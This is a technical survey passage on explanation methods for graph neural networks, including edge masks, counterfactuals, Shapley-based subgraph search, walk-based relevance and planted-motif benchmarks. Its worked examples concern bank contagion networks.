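Some newer methods can also add edges. De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, point out that CF-GNNExplainer multiplies its mask by the adjacency matrix. A missing edge has a zero in that matrix, so the mask cannot add it. Their method, XPlore, starts with the original edges plus a little random noise and lets the optimization change the entry for any pair of nodes. It can also switch node features off or adjust their values. In tests on 18 datasets, it improved the share of successful counterfactuals by up to 56.3% over earlier methods.

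In the original three-edge example, adding three more funding lines like C would lower the score from 2.5 to −0.5 and reverse the prediction with both loans still in place. In the version where no deletion reverses the prediction, removing both loans and adding one such funding line would reverse it. A supervisor can make similar changes, for example by arranging emergency funding. Requiring more capital would correspond to changing a node feature.

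But an added edge cannot show how distress spread, because distress cannot have passed along a loan that did not exist. In an epidemic, the data may omit a real contact, but if adding that contact changes the prediction, this is not evidence that the contact took place.

A search that can add any edge may also produce impossible ones. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that XPlore's altered molecules may break the rules of chemistry. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes another method, C2Explainer, for allowing only additions from a predefined graph. For bank networks, this restriction could help by limiting the search to loans that banks might realistically make.

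Deletion is still the usual approach, according to *ATEX-CF* (2026). That paper chooses additions and deletions using techniques from adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input meant to make a model fail. The similarity between explanations and attacks is a reason for caution, since a change that reverses a prediction may depend on a weakness in the GNN rather than a feature of the banking system.

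### One network for many predictions

GNNExplainer and CF-GNNExplainer start afresh for every prediction. PGExplainer instead trains one small neural network to score edges for many predictions. To explain the prediction for node $v$, Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, calculate the score of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ as

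$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v])$$

where $z$ is the GNN's final representation of a node and MLP is the small network. During training, PGExplainer uses these scores to sample random versions of the graph:

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\hat{e}_{ij}$ is the edge's weight, $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and a lower temperature $\tau$ moves the weights closer to 0 or 1. PGExplainer runs the GNN on several samples for each node, compares the results with the original predictions, and adjusts the small network to reduce the difference. After training, it can score all the edges for a new prediction in one pass.

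PGExplainer scores edges with a shared network. If the two troubled borrowers in the three-edge example have identical representations, it must give loans A and B the same score, whereas GNNExplainer could favour either one. But a shared network may miss a link that mattered in only one unusual crisis. PGExplainer also scores only edges, so it cannot show whether a prediction came from a bank's own accounts.

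GraphMask also shares a network across predictions, but it makes a separate decision about every edge in every layer. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, point out that simply deleting messages can make a GNN unstable if its training data had many more edges. GraphMask therefore replaces a dropped message $m$ with a learned baseline $b$:

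$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)} m_{u,v}^{(k)} + (1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}) b^{(k)}$$

GraphMask sets $z$ to 1 to keep the message from node $u$ to node $v$ in layer $k$, and to 0 to drop it. A small network computes $z$ from the two nodes' current representations and the message. Training minimizes the number of messages kept while keeping the GNN's output within a set tolerance of the original.

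Schlichtkrull and colleagues share the network to avoid what they call hindsight bias. A search that is given the prediction can find a small subgraph that reproduces it, even if the model used much more of the graph. They demonstrated this with a GNN that predicts whether a node has more edges of one colour than of another. The GNN was always right, so it must have counted all the edges of both colours.

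GNNExplainer found only 16.8% of those edges, because a single edge of the more common colour is enough to reproduce the answer. GraphMask found all of them, but a version of it fitted separately to each example found 26.2%. The same problem would arise with a GNN that predicts distress by adding up many small losses, since the smallest sufficient explanation could omit most of them.

Separate masks for each layer also show which layers use an edge. In the two-layer model of four banks, GraphMask could keep the arrow from bank 1 to bank 4 in the first layer and the arrow from bank 4 to bank 3 in the second. GNNExplainer gives each arrow one weight for both layers. In a question-answering model that Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied, the most common type of edge mattered only in the first layer. GraphMask still scores messages one at a time, whereas walk-based explainers score whole routes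 through the layers.

### Searching whole subgraphs

SubgraphX, from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), scores a connected subgraph as a whole. It starts from the full computation graph and removes one node at a time, along with its edges. If a removal disconnects the graph, it keeps the largest piece. It chooses removals by Monte Carlo tree search, balancing those that have led to high scores against those it has rarely tried, and returns the highest-scoring subgraph found within a size limit.

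The score is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph as one player and each other node as another. It then averages how much the subgraph adds to the predicted probability when different groups of the other players are present:

$$\phi(G_S) = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\left[f(S \cup \{G_S\}) - f(S)\right]$$

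$P$ is the set of all players, $S$ is a group that does not include the candidate, and $f$ is the model's probability for the original label.

In the three-edge example, suppose that leaving out a counterparty has the same effect as deleting its edge. Loan A adds 0.440 to the probability of distress when no other edge is present, which is closer to a measure of sufficiency, but only 0.302 when B and C are both present, which is closer to necessity. Averaged over all the groups, A and B each score 0.346 and C scores −0.146. A and B together score 0.667. A and B therefore tie if the explanation is limited to one counterparty, and it includes both if the limit is two.

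Calculating the value exactly would take too long on most graphs. Yuan and colleagues sample 100 groups for each subgraph and ignore nodes too far away to interact with it through the GNN's layers. They also leave the excluded nodes in the graph and set their features to zero, which brings back the problem of informative zeros.

In a test on 50 molecules, removing highly connected nodes first cut the average time from 107 to 22 seconds, but the resulting explanations had less effect on the prediction. In a bank network, this shortcut would remove the most connected banks first, and those may matter most for contagion.

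Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, also use Monte Carlo tree search, but their main score combines the effects of keeping and removing the subgraph. By their formula, loan A alone scores 0.46 and both loans together score 0.84. Users can also favour explanations that stay stable when the graph changes slightly, or that resemble patterns in a library they supply. In a study of contagion, a library with chains of failing banks could tilt the search towards such chains and make the explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

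### GNNs that choose their own subgraph

All the methods so far explain a GNN after its training. A self-explaining GNN chooses a subgraph as part of making its prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* writes this as $g(G) = f(q(G))$, where the extractor $q$ selects or weights the edges and the classifier $f$ makes the prediction from the result. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, give the general training objective as

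$$\max_{G_S} \; I(G_S; Y) - \beta R(G_S)$$

The first term is the mutual information between the subgraph and the true label, and $R$ is a penalty that keeps the subgraph concise. Some designs penalize the subgraph's size, and others limit how much information it can carry from the original graph. Still others rely on attention scores or are said to isolate causes.

A self-explaining GNN cannot explain a model that a supervisor already uses, because its two parts are trained together. It would have to replace that model, possibly with some loss of accuracy. In one test by Tai and colleagues, accuracy was about 95–97% with a weak penalty and 81% with the strongest. If the explainer is instead applied after the model is trained, a strong penalty can spoil the explanation but does not change the model.

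The main advantage is that the classifier makes its prediction from the selected subgraph. However, the extractor takes the whole graph as input, so an edge it leaves out can still influence which others it keeps. Tai and colleagues reran several models on the explanations those models had produced and found that some edge scores changed. On artificial data, these were mostly the scores of edges outside the planted pattern. They propose lowering the scores of unstable edges, which increases computation by about 4–6%.

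Self-explaining models can also leave out redundant routes. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that several common training objectives favour the smallest subgraph that preserves the label, provided the model is perfectly accurate and either keeps or drops each edge. In the three-edge example, that subgraph is a single loan.

Such a small subgraph may reveal little about the model's rule. In one of the paper's examples, one model checks whether a graph has any edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. When both output yes, any single edge is a smallest explanation for either model.

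Some self-explaining models identify patterns that apply to a whole class. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces GraphOracle, which learns how strongly each class depends on a set of sampled subgraphs. Like GNNExplainer's class prototypes, its explanations describe a typical pattern rather than a particular route.

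### Cost and access to the model

The methods require different levels of access to the GNN. A supervisor who can only submit data to a bank's model and read its predictions could use SubgraphX, but not the standard versions of gradient-based methods.

| Method | What it looks for | Access to the GNN | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Low total edge weight that preserves the prediction | Gradients | A new optimization for each prediction |
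| PGExplainer | The same, across many predictions | Node representations and gradients | Training once, then one pass per prediction |
| GraphMask | Fewest messages in each layer that preserve the output | Node representations, messages and gradients | Training once, then one masked run per prediction |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Fewest deletions that change the prediction | Gradients | A new optimization for each prediction |
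| SubgraphX | Connected subgraph with the highest Shapley value | Inputs and outputs | Many runs of the GNN for each prediction |
| Self-explaining GNN | Small subgraph that predicts the true label | Control over training | Training a new model |

Yuan and colleagues timed three of the methods on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms. SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule, GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds, and PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. At those speeds, PGExplainer takes less total time than GNNExplainer, including training, from the 23rd molecule onward. These times depend heavily on the set-up, and Luo and colleagues report less than a second per explanation for GNNExplainer on their own datasets.

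Even the longest of these times would be acceptable for explaining one prediction about one bank. Speed matters more when a supervisor wants to explain thousands of stress scenarios, or to repeat a search from different starting points to find routes that the first explanation left out.

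## What mathematical analysis shows about edge masks and message paths

For simple GNNs, He and colleagues show that GNNExplainer keeps the edges that push the model towards its prediction and drops the others, so the mask doesn't distinguish links that protect a bank from links that make no difference. Similar algebra shows why a set of important edges need not form a path.

### The sign of each edge

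The rule is exact for a GNN with one linear layer. He and colleagues assume two classes, no constant term and a sigmoid function applied to the score $z$. Each edge then adds a fixed positive or negative amount to $z$, regardless of the other edges. GNNExplainer's loss falls as $z$ rises, so without penalties the best mask contains every edge that raises $z$ and none that lowers it. This is why GNNExplainer drops the funding, C, in the example of the bank with three links. The constant of −0.5 in that example doesn't affect the choice.

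In a deeper GNN, the effect of an edge can depend on its own weight and on the other edges. The gradient $\partial z/\partial\omega$ measures how much the score changes when the edge's weight $\omega$ rises slightly. If $\omega^*$ is the weight that best preserves the prediction, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega} > 0 \text{ for all } \omega \in [0,1] \;\Rightarrow\; \omega^* = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega} < 0 \text{ for all } \omega \in [0,1] \;\Rightarrow\; \omega^* = 0$$

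If the gradient is always positive, raising the weight always raises the score, which raises the probability of the predicted label. The best weight is therefore the highest one allowed. If the gradient is always negative, the best weight is 0 by the same reasoning.

This result concerns one edge at a time, with the other weights fixed, whereas GNNExplainer changes all the weights together. The gradient's sign can also change as the edge's own weight changes, even in a linear GNN. Suppose one weight covers both directions of a link between two banks. In a two-layer model, a message can go out along the link and come back, so it is multiplied by the weight twice. If $z = 3\omega^2 - 2\omega$, the gradient is negative below a weight of one third and positive above it, so a search moves towards 1 if it starts at 0.5 but towards 0 if it starts at 0.3.

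He and colleagues measured how often these sign changes occur. They trained three common types of GNN, with one to five layers, on five node-classification and three graph-classification datasets, and lowered the edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. Only a small percentage of the gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. The rule is therefore more reliable for a model that predicts distress at a single bank than for one that predicts a crisis in the whole system. However, some of the GNNs predicted poorly, with accuracy between 24% and 65% on three networks of university websites, so their gradients may not resemble those of a model accurate enough to use.

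The rule also implies that GNNExplainer largely ignores the size of an edge's effect. Suppose the bank with three links makes a third, smaller loan that adds 0.5 to its distress score, while A and B add 2 each. With only the usual size penalty of 0.005, the best mask gives all three loans a weight of 1. A supervisor who ranked the loans by weight would treat the small loan as equal to the large ones.

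### The Negative Evidence experiment

He and colleagues tested the rule on a task from *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021). They generated four graphs for training and one for testing. Each had 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 were blue and the rest were gray. A one-layer linear GNN learned to predict with perfect accuracy whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours.

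When the model predicts "more red", edges to red nodes are positive evidence, edges to blue nodes are negative evidence, and edges to gray nodes are irrelevant. The table shows the weights the analysis predicts if the search runs to the end.

| Edge to | Effect on the score for "more red" | Weight when explaining "more red" | Weight when explaining "more blue" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
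| Red node | Raises it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue node | Lowers it | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Gray node | Almost none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blue edges go to 0 because they lower the score. Gray edges hardly affect the loss, so without the size penalty they would stay near their starting weight of about 0.5. The penalty pulls every weight down equally, and nothing pulls the gray edges back up, so blue and gray edges look the same in the finished mask.

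He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's masks with the predicted rule, which gives an edge a 1 if its gradient is above the size penalty of 0.001 and a 0 otherwise. The two matched almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9979, where 1 means that two lists of weights are proportional. To make sure the search finished, they set the learning rate to 0.5, which is 50 times the PyTorch Geometric default. They also turned off the entropy penalty, because all the explanations would be connected anyway. An analyst who uses the default settings may get a less clear-cut mask.

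For a four-layer GNN that predicted how far a person was from the nearest infected one, the similarity was 0.85. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because masks without negative weights easily resemble each other. If 72% of the edges had positive gradients, a mask that kept every edge would also score 0.85.

Subtracting the mask for the opposite class from the original mask restores the distinction, as the last column of the table shows. In the experiment, the difference between the masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9741 with the actual gradients.

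When He and colleagues repeated the test with three classes of node (red, blue and green), GNNExplainer again followed the positive gradients, with a similarity of 0.9977. But because no class had a single opposite, the model could learn the evidence for each class separately, so the gradients no longer marked edges to other colours as negative. If a model rates banks as sound, stressed or failing, an analyst would have to explain each rating in turn.

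### Protective links in contagion

Whether distress spreads often depends on the balance between links that transmit losses and links that help absorb them. For example, a bank might have lent to a troubled bank (A) and receive a large line of funding from a sound one (C), with a distress score of $z = 2A - 3C - 0.5$. The model gives a probability of distress of 0.18 and predicts that the bank is safe. If the funding ended, the probability would rise to 0.82. GNNExplainer's explanation of the original prediction keeps C but gives A a weight of 0, the same as a loan that makes no difference. A supervisor would learn that the funding matters but not what it protects the bank from.

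Methods that give signed scores avoid this problem, but their signs need careful reading. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a GNN on a simple model of infection in which a sick person infects every neighbour who is not immune, unless their contact is only virtual. They explained the prediction that one person would be infected using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output among its inputs. The scores were positive for the sick neighbour and for the contact being physical, and negative for the fact that the person was not yet sick. Being healthy is evidence against being sick one step later, but it does not protect anyone from infection, so a negative score does not by itself identify a protective factor.

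Some newer methods discard the sign of a link's effect. *FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weakens one message in one layer at a time and records the absolute change in the prediction. This separates protective links from irrelevant ones, since weakening a protective link changes the prediction. However, it ranks a protective link and a dangerous one equally if their effects are the same size.

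### Why a set of edges is not a path

Even with the right signs, edge scores don't show which edges worked together. To see this, we can unroll the GNN by drawing a separate copy of every node for each layer, so that each edge runs from one layer to the next. He and colleagues use this view to write the output of a linear GNN with $L$ layers as a sum over message paths:

$$z_v = \sum_{j_0 \to j_1 \to \cdots \to j_L = v} \left(\omega^{(1)}_{j_0 j_1} \cdots \omega^{(L)}_{j_{L-1} j_L}\right) W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)} x_{j_0}$$

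Each term starts with the features $x$ of one node and follows one route to the predicted node $v$. Along the way, the GNN multiplies the features by the parameters $W$ of each layer and the weight $\omega$ of each edge. Setting an edge's weight to zero in one layer removes every path that uses that edge in that layer.

Consider four nodes, P, Q, R and T, and a two-layer GNN that predicts a score for T. P and Q each have a feature of 1, and R and T have 0. Every node adds up its neighbours' messages, multiplied by the strength of the edge, and does not keep its own number. Three message paths reach T:

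- P→Q→T contributes 0.5.
- P→R→T contributes 0.3.
- Q→R→T contributes 0.3.

The total is 1.1. The score of an edge is the sum of the paths that run through it.

| Edge | Strength | Layer in which it matters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R→T | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| P→Q | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Q→T | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| P→R | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Q→R | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

R→T scores highest only because two weaker paths share it, and it is not on the strongest path. The highest-scoring edges in layers 1 and 2 are P→Q and R→T, which don't connect because the first ends at Q and the second starts at R. An explanation limited to the two highest-scoring edges would contain R→T and either P→Q or Q→T. Neither pair contains a complete message path, so the GNN's score with only those edges would be zero. With only P→Q and Q→T, it would be 0.5.

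A larger explanation can include a path that no message takes. All five edges have positive gradients, and with the usual size penalty GNNExplainer's best mask keeps all of them. A reader could then trace a chain from P through Q and R to T, but that chain has three steps and the model has only two layers.

FSX can have the first problem. Feng and colleagues select the individual messages with the largest effects and combine their edges into a subgraph. They infer that these messages lie on the model's main reasoning paths, but their selection method doesn't require the messages to connect. In the example, with a limit of two messages, FSX would choose one of the same disconnected pairs.

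He and colleagues also prove that in a linear GNN the edge scores within each layer add up to the output. In the table, both layers sum to 1.1. Removing several edges from the same layer lowers the output by exactly the sum of their scores, but this doesn't hold for edges in different layers. P→Q and Q→T have a combined score of 1.0, yet removing both lowers the output by only 0.5, because they lie on the same path.

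Most GNNs are not linear. They often use ReLU, a function that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. He et al. show that the result about layers holds on average for these networks if every ReLU unit is active independently and with the same probability. That assumption is unlikely to hold in a crisis, when many banks deteriorate together. In the paper's experiments, however, the gradient of an edge in a given layer was very similar to the effect of removing that edge.

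ReLU matters most when losses act jointly. In the four-bank example, bank 4 fails only because it suffers two losses. A GNN could represent this as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are both 1, which gives an output of 0.5. The two paths contribute 1 each and the constant subtracts 1.5. Cutting either path reduces the output to zero, although subtracting that path's contribution from 0.5 would give −0.5. The path contributions divide up the model's output but don't show that both losses were needed.

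### Scoring whole walks

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, developed GNN-LRP to score paths through the layers directly. They call these paths walks, because a path can revisit a node or stay at the same one. They score whole walks because the graph enters the calculation again at every layer, so the output depends on products of edges. An ordinary gradient measures the effect of each edge separately and does not isolate these products.

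GNN-LRP works backwards from the output. At each layer, it divides a node's share of the prediction among the nodes that sent it messages, in proportion to what each one contributed. In the example, the output of 1.1 at T splits into 0.5 for Q and 0.6 for R. Q's share goes entirely to P, while R's share splits equally between P and Q. This gives the three path contributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. For a common type of GNN, the rule is

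$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK} h_j w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J}\sum_{j \in J} \lambda_{JK} h_j w^{\wedge}_{jk}} R_{kL\ldots}, \qquad w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

Uppercase letters stand for nodes and lowercase letters for neurons, which are the individual numbers a node carries. $R$ is the share of the prediction that reaches a point on the walk, $\lambda$ is the strength of the edge, $h$ is the neuron's value and $w$ is a learned parameter. A higher $\gamma$ gives more influence to positive parameters, which makes the scores less noisy. Changing $\gamma$ can also change the ranking of the walks, so two analysts who use different values may get different paths from the same model.

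Walk scores can be positive or negative, and an analyst can add them up to get scores for edges, nodes or subgraphs. The analyst can't recover the walk scores from these sums, since the five edge scores in the example don't show which edges belong to the same walk.

GNN-LRP is hard to scale because it needs a separate backward pass for each walk, and the number of walks can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) estimate that scoring every walk for a four-layer GNN on a graph of 1,000 people would take more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years. Bank networks can be much smaller. The euro area network with 199 banking groups and 1,264 exposures has about six incoming arrows per bank. A three-layer GNN would typically have a few hundred walks to each bank, though more to highly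 connected ones, and a supervisor could score them all.

### Finding the strongest walk

On larger graphs, an analyst who wants only the total for a subgraph can avoid listing every walk by combining walks that share an edge, for example by computing $(0.3 + 0.3) \times 1$ instead of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1$. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses this method so that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers.

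The method in their 2023 paper finds the strongest single walk by working backwards through the layers and keeping only the best continuation from each point. This is exact for walks between individual neurons, if the search first ranks the walks by absolute size to deal with negative values. But a walk between people or banks combines many neuron-level walks, and the best continuation for one neuron may not be best for another. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, AMP-ave, which chooses each step by averaging over neurons. They checked it against a full search on ten samples from each of four datasets. It was generally accurate with $\gamma$ at 0.2 or more but not at 0, and they have no theoretical guarantee of its accuracy.

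AMP-ave can also list the strongest walks. After finding the strongest one, it groups the other walks by the layer where they first depart from it and searches each group separately, then repeats this for the next strongest. On the graph of 1,000 people, it found one walk in 0.14 seconds and 25 in 1.2 seconds, while GNNExplainer took 61 seconds to score the edges.

He and colleagues offer a variant that postpones the averaging. It works as follows.

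1. Start at the predicted node in the last layer.
2. Go back one layer. For each node there, score every available continuation to the output, using all the node's neurons, and save the best one.
3. Repeat until the first layer.
4. Choose the starting node with the highest score and follow the saved steps to the output.

The new algorithm takes $O(L(|V| + |E|)\,\gamma(\bar{p}))$ time, where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of nodes and edges, and $\gamma(\bar{p})$ is the time needed to multiply matrices as large as the GNN's widest layer. This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the LRP setting. Xiong and colleagues' estimate for AMP-ave grows with the square of the number of nodes, but He and colleagues show that AMP-ave also needs to visit only the edges that exist. For the euro area network, that means 1,463 nodes and edges per layer instead of 39,601 pairs of banks. On simulated infections, the new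 algorithm recovered more of the known chains than AMP-ave in about the same time.

The algorithm from He and colleagues can miss the highest-value walk because it saves only one continuation per node. This can happen even in a GNN without skip connections, which carry information past a layer, although they describe the algorithm as exact for all such GNNs. Suppose node U carries two numbers, and two routes lead from it to the output, one passing on only the first number and the other only the second. Two sources each add 2 to the first number, and another source adds 3 to the second. At U, the algorithm keeps the first route because it passes on 4 in total, and discards the second. It then returns a walk worth 2 and misses the one worth 3. The problem cannot arise if each node carries a single number and no contribution is negative.

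The strongest walk is also not always the strongest route through the network. In the original four-bank model, each bank keeps its own number from one layer to the next, so a message can wait at a bank. Bank 4's score after two layers is 1.25, which comes from three walks:

- Bank 1's message waits at bank 1 and then moves to bank 4, contributing 0.5.
- It moves to bank 4 and waits there, contributing another 0.5.
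- It goes through bank 2, contributing 0.25.

The first two walks use the same arrow from bank 1 to bank 4 and differ only in when the message moves. In general, a chain of $d$ links appears as $\binom{L}{d}$ walks in a GNN with $L$ layers, so a two-link chain appears as six walks in a four-layer model. To compare routes, an analyst has to add up the walks that follow the same links, because a list of the top walks can show one route several times and leave out another.

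## Tests on graphs with a planted answer

The algebra gives exact results only for simple GNNs. To test explainers on other models, researchers build graphs that contain a known pattern, train a GNN to recognize it, and check whether the explainer returns that pattern. This measures plausibility, because the designer knows what determines the labels but not what the trained GNN relies on. A high score is evidence of faithfulness only if the GNN needs the whole pattern to get the labels right.

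### Houses, cycles and grids

In 2019, Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on four artificial datasets, each built by attaching many copies of a small pattern, or motif, to a larger base graph.

| Dataset | Base graph | Motif | What the GNN predicts for a node |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Random graph of 300 nodes, a few of them highly connected | 80 five-node "houses" | Top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside |
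| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs joined together | Houses | The same roles, and which of the two graphs the node is in |
| Tree-Cycles | Binary tree with eight levels | 80 six-node cycles | On a cycle or not |
| Tree-Grid | The same tree | Three-by-three grids | In a grid or not |

"GNNExplainer: Generating Explanations for Graph Neural Networks" counts the motif's edges as the right answer and measures how well the edge weights separate them from all other edges. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives on average, and up to 43.0% more accurate on Tree-Grid, the hardest dataset.

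The two alternatives were fairly weak. One used the gradient of the GNN's loss with respect to each edge. The other used the attention weights of a separate GNN, which learns how much each neighbour should count. Those weights are the same whichever node's prediction is being explained, so they cannot show that an edge matters for one node but not another.

Ying and colleagues set the size limit to the true motif's size, so the explanation subgraphs in the paper's figures look cleaner than they would with a guessed limit. This choice matters less for a score based on all the edge weights, which needs no cut-off.

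The paper's evidence from real data is qualitative. One dataset has 4,337 molecules, labeled by whether they cause mutations in a species of bacteria. In the example shown, GNNExplainer picked out a carbon ring and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already associated with mutations. The other dataset has 2,000 Reddit threads, in which nodes are users and edges are replies. For question-and-answer threads, the explanations showed two or three users connected to many others, which is consistent with a few experts answering many questions. For general discussions, the explanations looked more like trees. These examples are plausible, but Ying and colleagues did not count how often such patterns appeared or show that the GNN depended on them.

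### Why the planted motif may be the wrong answer

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber and colleagues, 2021) and *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) challenged this kind of test. Their objections are that several subgraphs may each be enough for the same prediction, that the GNN may have learned something other than the motif, and that a trivial explanation may do as well as a real one.

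The house motif illustrates the first two. Its six edges form a triangle (the two sides of the roof and the beam below them) and a square (the beam, the walls and the floor). Himmelhuber and colleagues trained a three-layer GNN on BA-Shapes and gave it different parts of the house around nodes at the left end of the beam. The GNN predicted the correct label in nearly all cases, with similarly low entropy, whether it received the whole house, only the triangle or only the square.

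Recall is the share of the planted edges that an explanation includes. Suppose that a GNN recognizes nodes in the middle of the house by the triangle. A perfectly faithful explanation would then contain three of the six planted edges, for a recall of 0.5. With a limit of six edges, GNNExplainer's average recall for these nodes was 0.51. That score could mean that GNNExplainer found everything the GNN used or that it missed half of it.

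Himmelhuber and colleagues tested trivial explanations by comparing the house with the entire computation graph and with the predicted node alone. Lower entropy means the GNN was more certain of its label.

| What the GNN receives | Entropy for top nodes | Middle nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The whole computation graph | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The predicted node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

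For top nodes, the node by itself did almost as well as the house. For middle nodes, the whole computation graph did slightly better than the house. The house had a clear advantage over both alternatives only for bottom nodes.

Himmelhuber and colleagues propose choosing the right answer after training. The tester would try candidate motifs around each type of node, check which ones give the correct label with low entropy, and use the best as the standard. This bases the standard on the trained GNN's behaviour, but it favours explainers that look for sufficient subgraphs, as GNNExplainer does. It also still selects only one motif when two work equally well. In a bank network where two loans each support a prediction of distress, the search would have the same problem as the explainer it is meant to test.

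### What the accuracy score leaves out

Most of these tests report the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen planted edge has a higher weight than a randomly chosen edge that was not planted. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random weights score 0.5 on average.

The ROC AUC can be high even when the explanation is wrong. For example, a computation graph might have six planted edges and 300 others. If an explainer ranks six wrong edges first, the six planted edges next and the rest last, each planted edge outranks 294 of the 300 others, so the ROC AUC is 0.98. But an explanation limited to the top six edges contains none of the planted ones.

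Himmelhuber and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which depends on how many of the top-ranked edges are correct. Their results for GNNExplainer differ greatly between the two measures.

| Nodes | ROC AUC | PR AUC | Recall with 6 edges | Recall with 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Middle of the house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
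| Bottom of the house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Cycle | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Even when Himmelhuber and colleagues limited the explanation to six edges, the true size of the motif, GNNExplainer missed between a third and a half of the motif. With a limit of 20 edges, it recovers most of the motif, but at least 14 of the 20 edges are outside it.

They also ran the GNN again on the final subgraphs. With the limit of six, the predicted label changed for 66% of the top nodes. Across all of BA-Shapes, it changed for 19% of nodes, compared with 18% for PGExplainer. An explanation of the correct size was therefore often not enough to reproduce the prediction it was supposed to explain.

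### Benchmarks with better-controlled answers

These objections led to more carefully designed tests. Faber and colleagues argued for controlled benchmarks in which the evidence for each label is known, with different benchmarks for different aspects of a GNN. Their paper's code includes three such tasks, one of which simulates an infection.

Agarwal and colleagues (2022) took a more general approach in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*. They considered the right answers in existing datasets missing or unreliable, and built ShapeGGen, part of the GraphXAI toolkit, which generates graphs along with the explanations an explainer should find. Users can vary the graphs' size, how unevenly connections are distributed, and whether connected nodes tend to belong to the same class.

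This variety is useful for studying banks, whose networks don't resemble a binary tree with cycles attached. A tester could check whether an explainer still works when a few nodes have most of the connections. But a generator controls only what determines the labels, so if a GNN learns a shortcut, the planted answer is still the wrong standard for judging whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

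One solution is to define the correct answer by what the model computes. *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) does this for edge scores, so it tests faithfulness. The example of the bank with three links shows how this differs from a planted motif. The model's score is $2A + 2B - C - 0.5$, so the correct answer is that A and B raise the score equally and C lowers it. That answer would be the same even if the bank's distress in the data had come only from B. An explainer that returned B alone would then match the data but misdescribe the model.

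### The same explainer on different GNNs

How easily explainers find a planted motif can depend on which GNN they are explaining, even among GNNs trained on the same data. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, by Longa and colleagues, compares 12 explainers on eight GNN architectures and six artificial datasets. The study measures plausibility as the ROC AUC between the explanation and the planted nodes, and fidelity by comparing the GNN's predictions before and after removing part of the graph. It explains only correct predictions.

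On the four datasets where the GNN classifies whole graphs, SubgraphX had the best average rank for plausibility, ahead of GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer had the best average rank on the other two, BA-Shapes and a simulated infection, where the GNN classifies nodes. On BA-Shapes alone, however, Grad-CAM, which scores nodes using gradients from the GNN's last layer, did best, and SubgraphX did no better than chance. The rankings count only the class that each explainer explained best, so they are weak evidence of how well it handled the others.

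GNNExplainer's scores varied widely between GNN architectures. In the Grid dataset, half of the graphs contain a three-by-three grid, and the GNN has to identify them. GNNExplainer's plausibility was 0.81 for one architecture and 0.74 for the graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple design that averages neighbours' messages. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds the messages up, classified every graph correctly, but GNNExplainer's plausibility for it was only 0.33, so the grid's nodes tended to rank below the rest of the graph.

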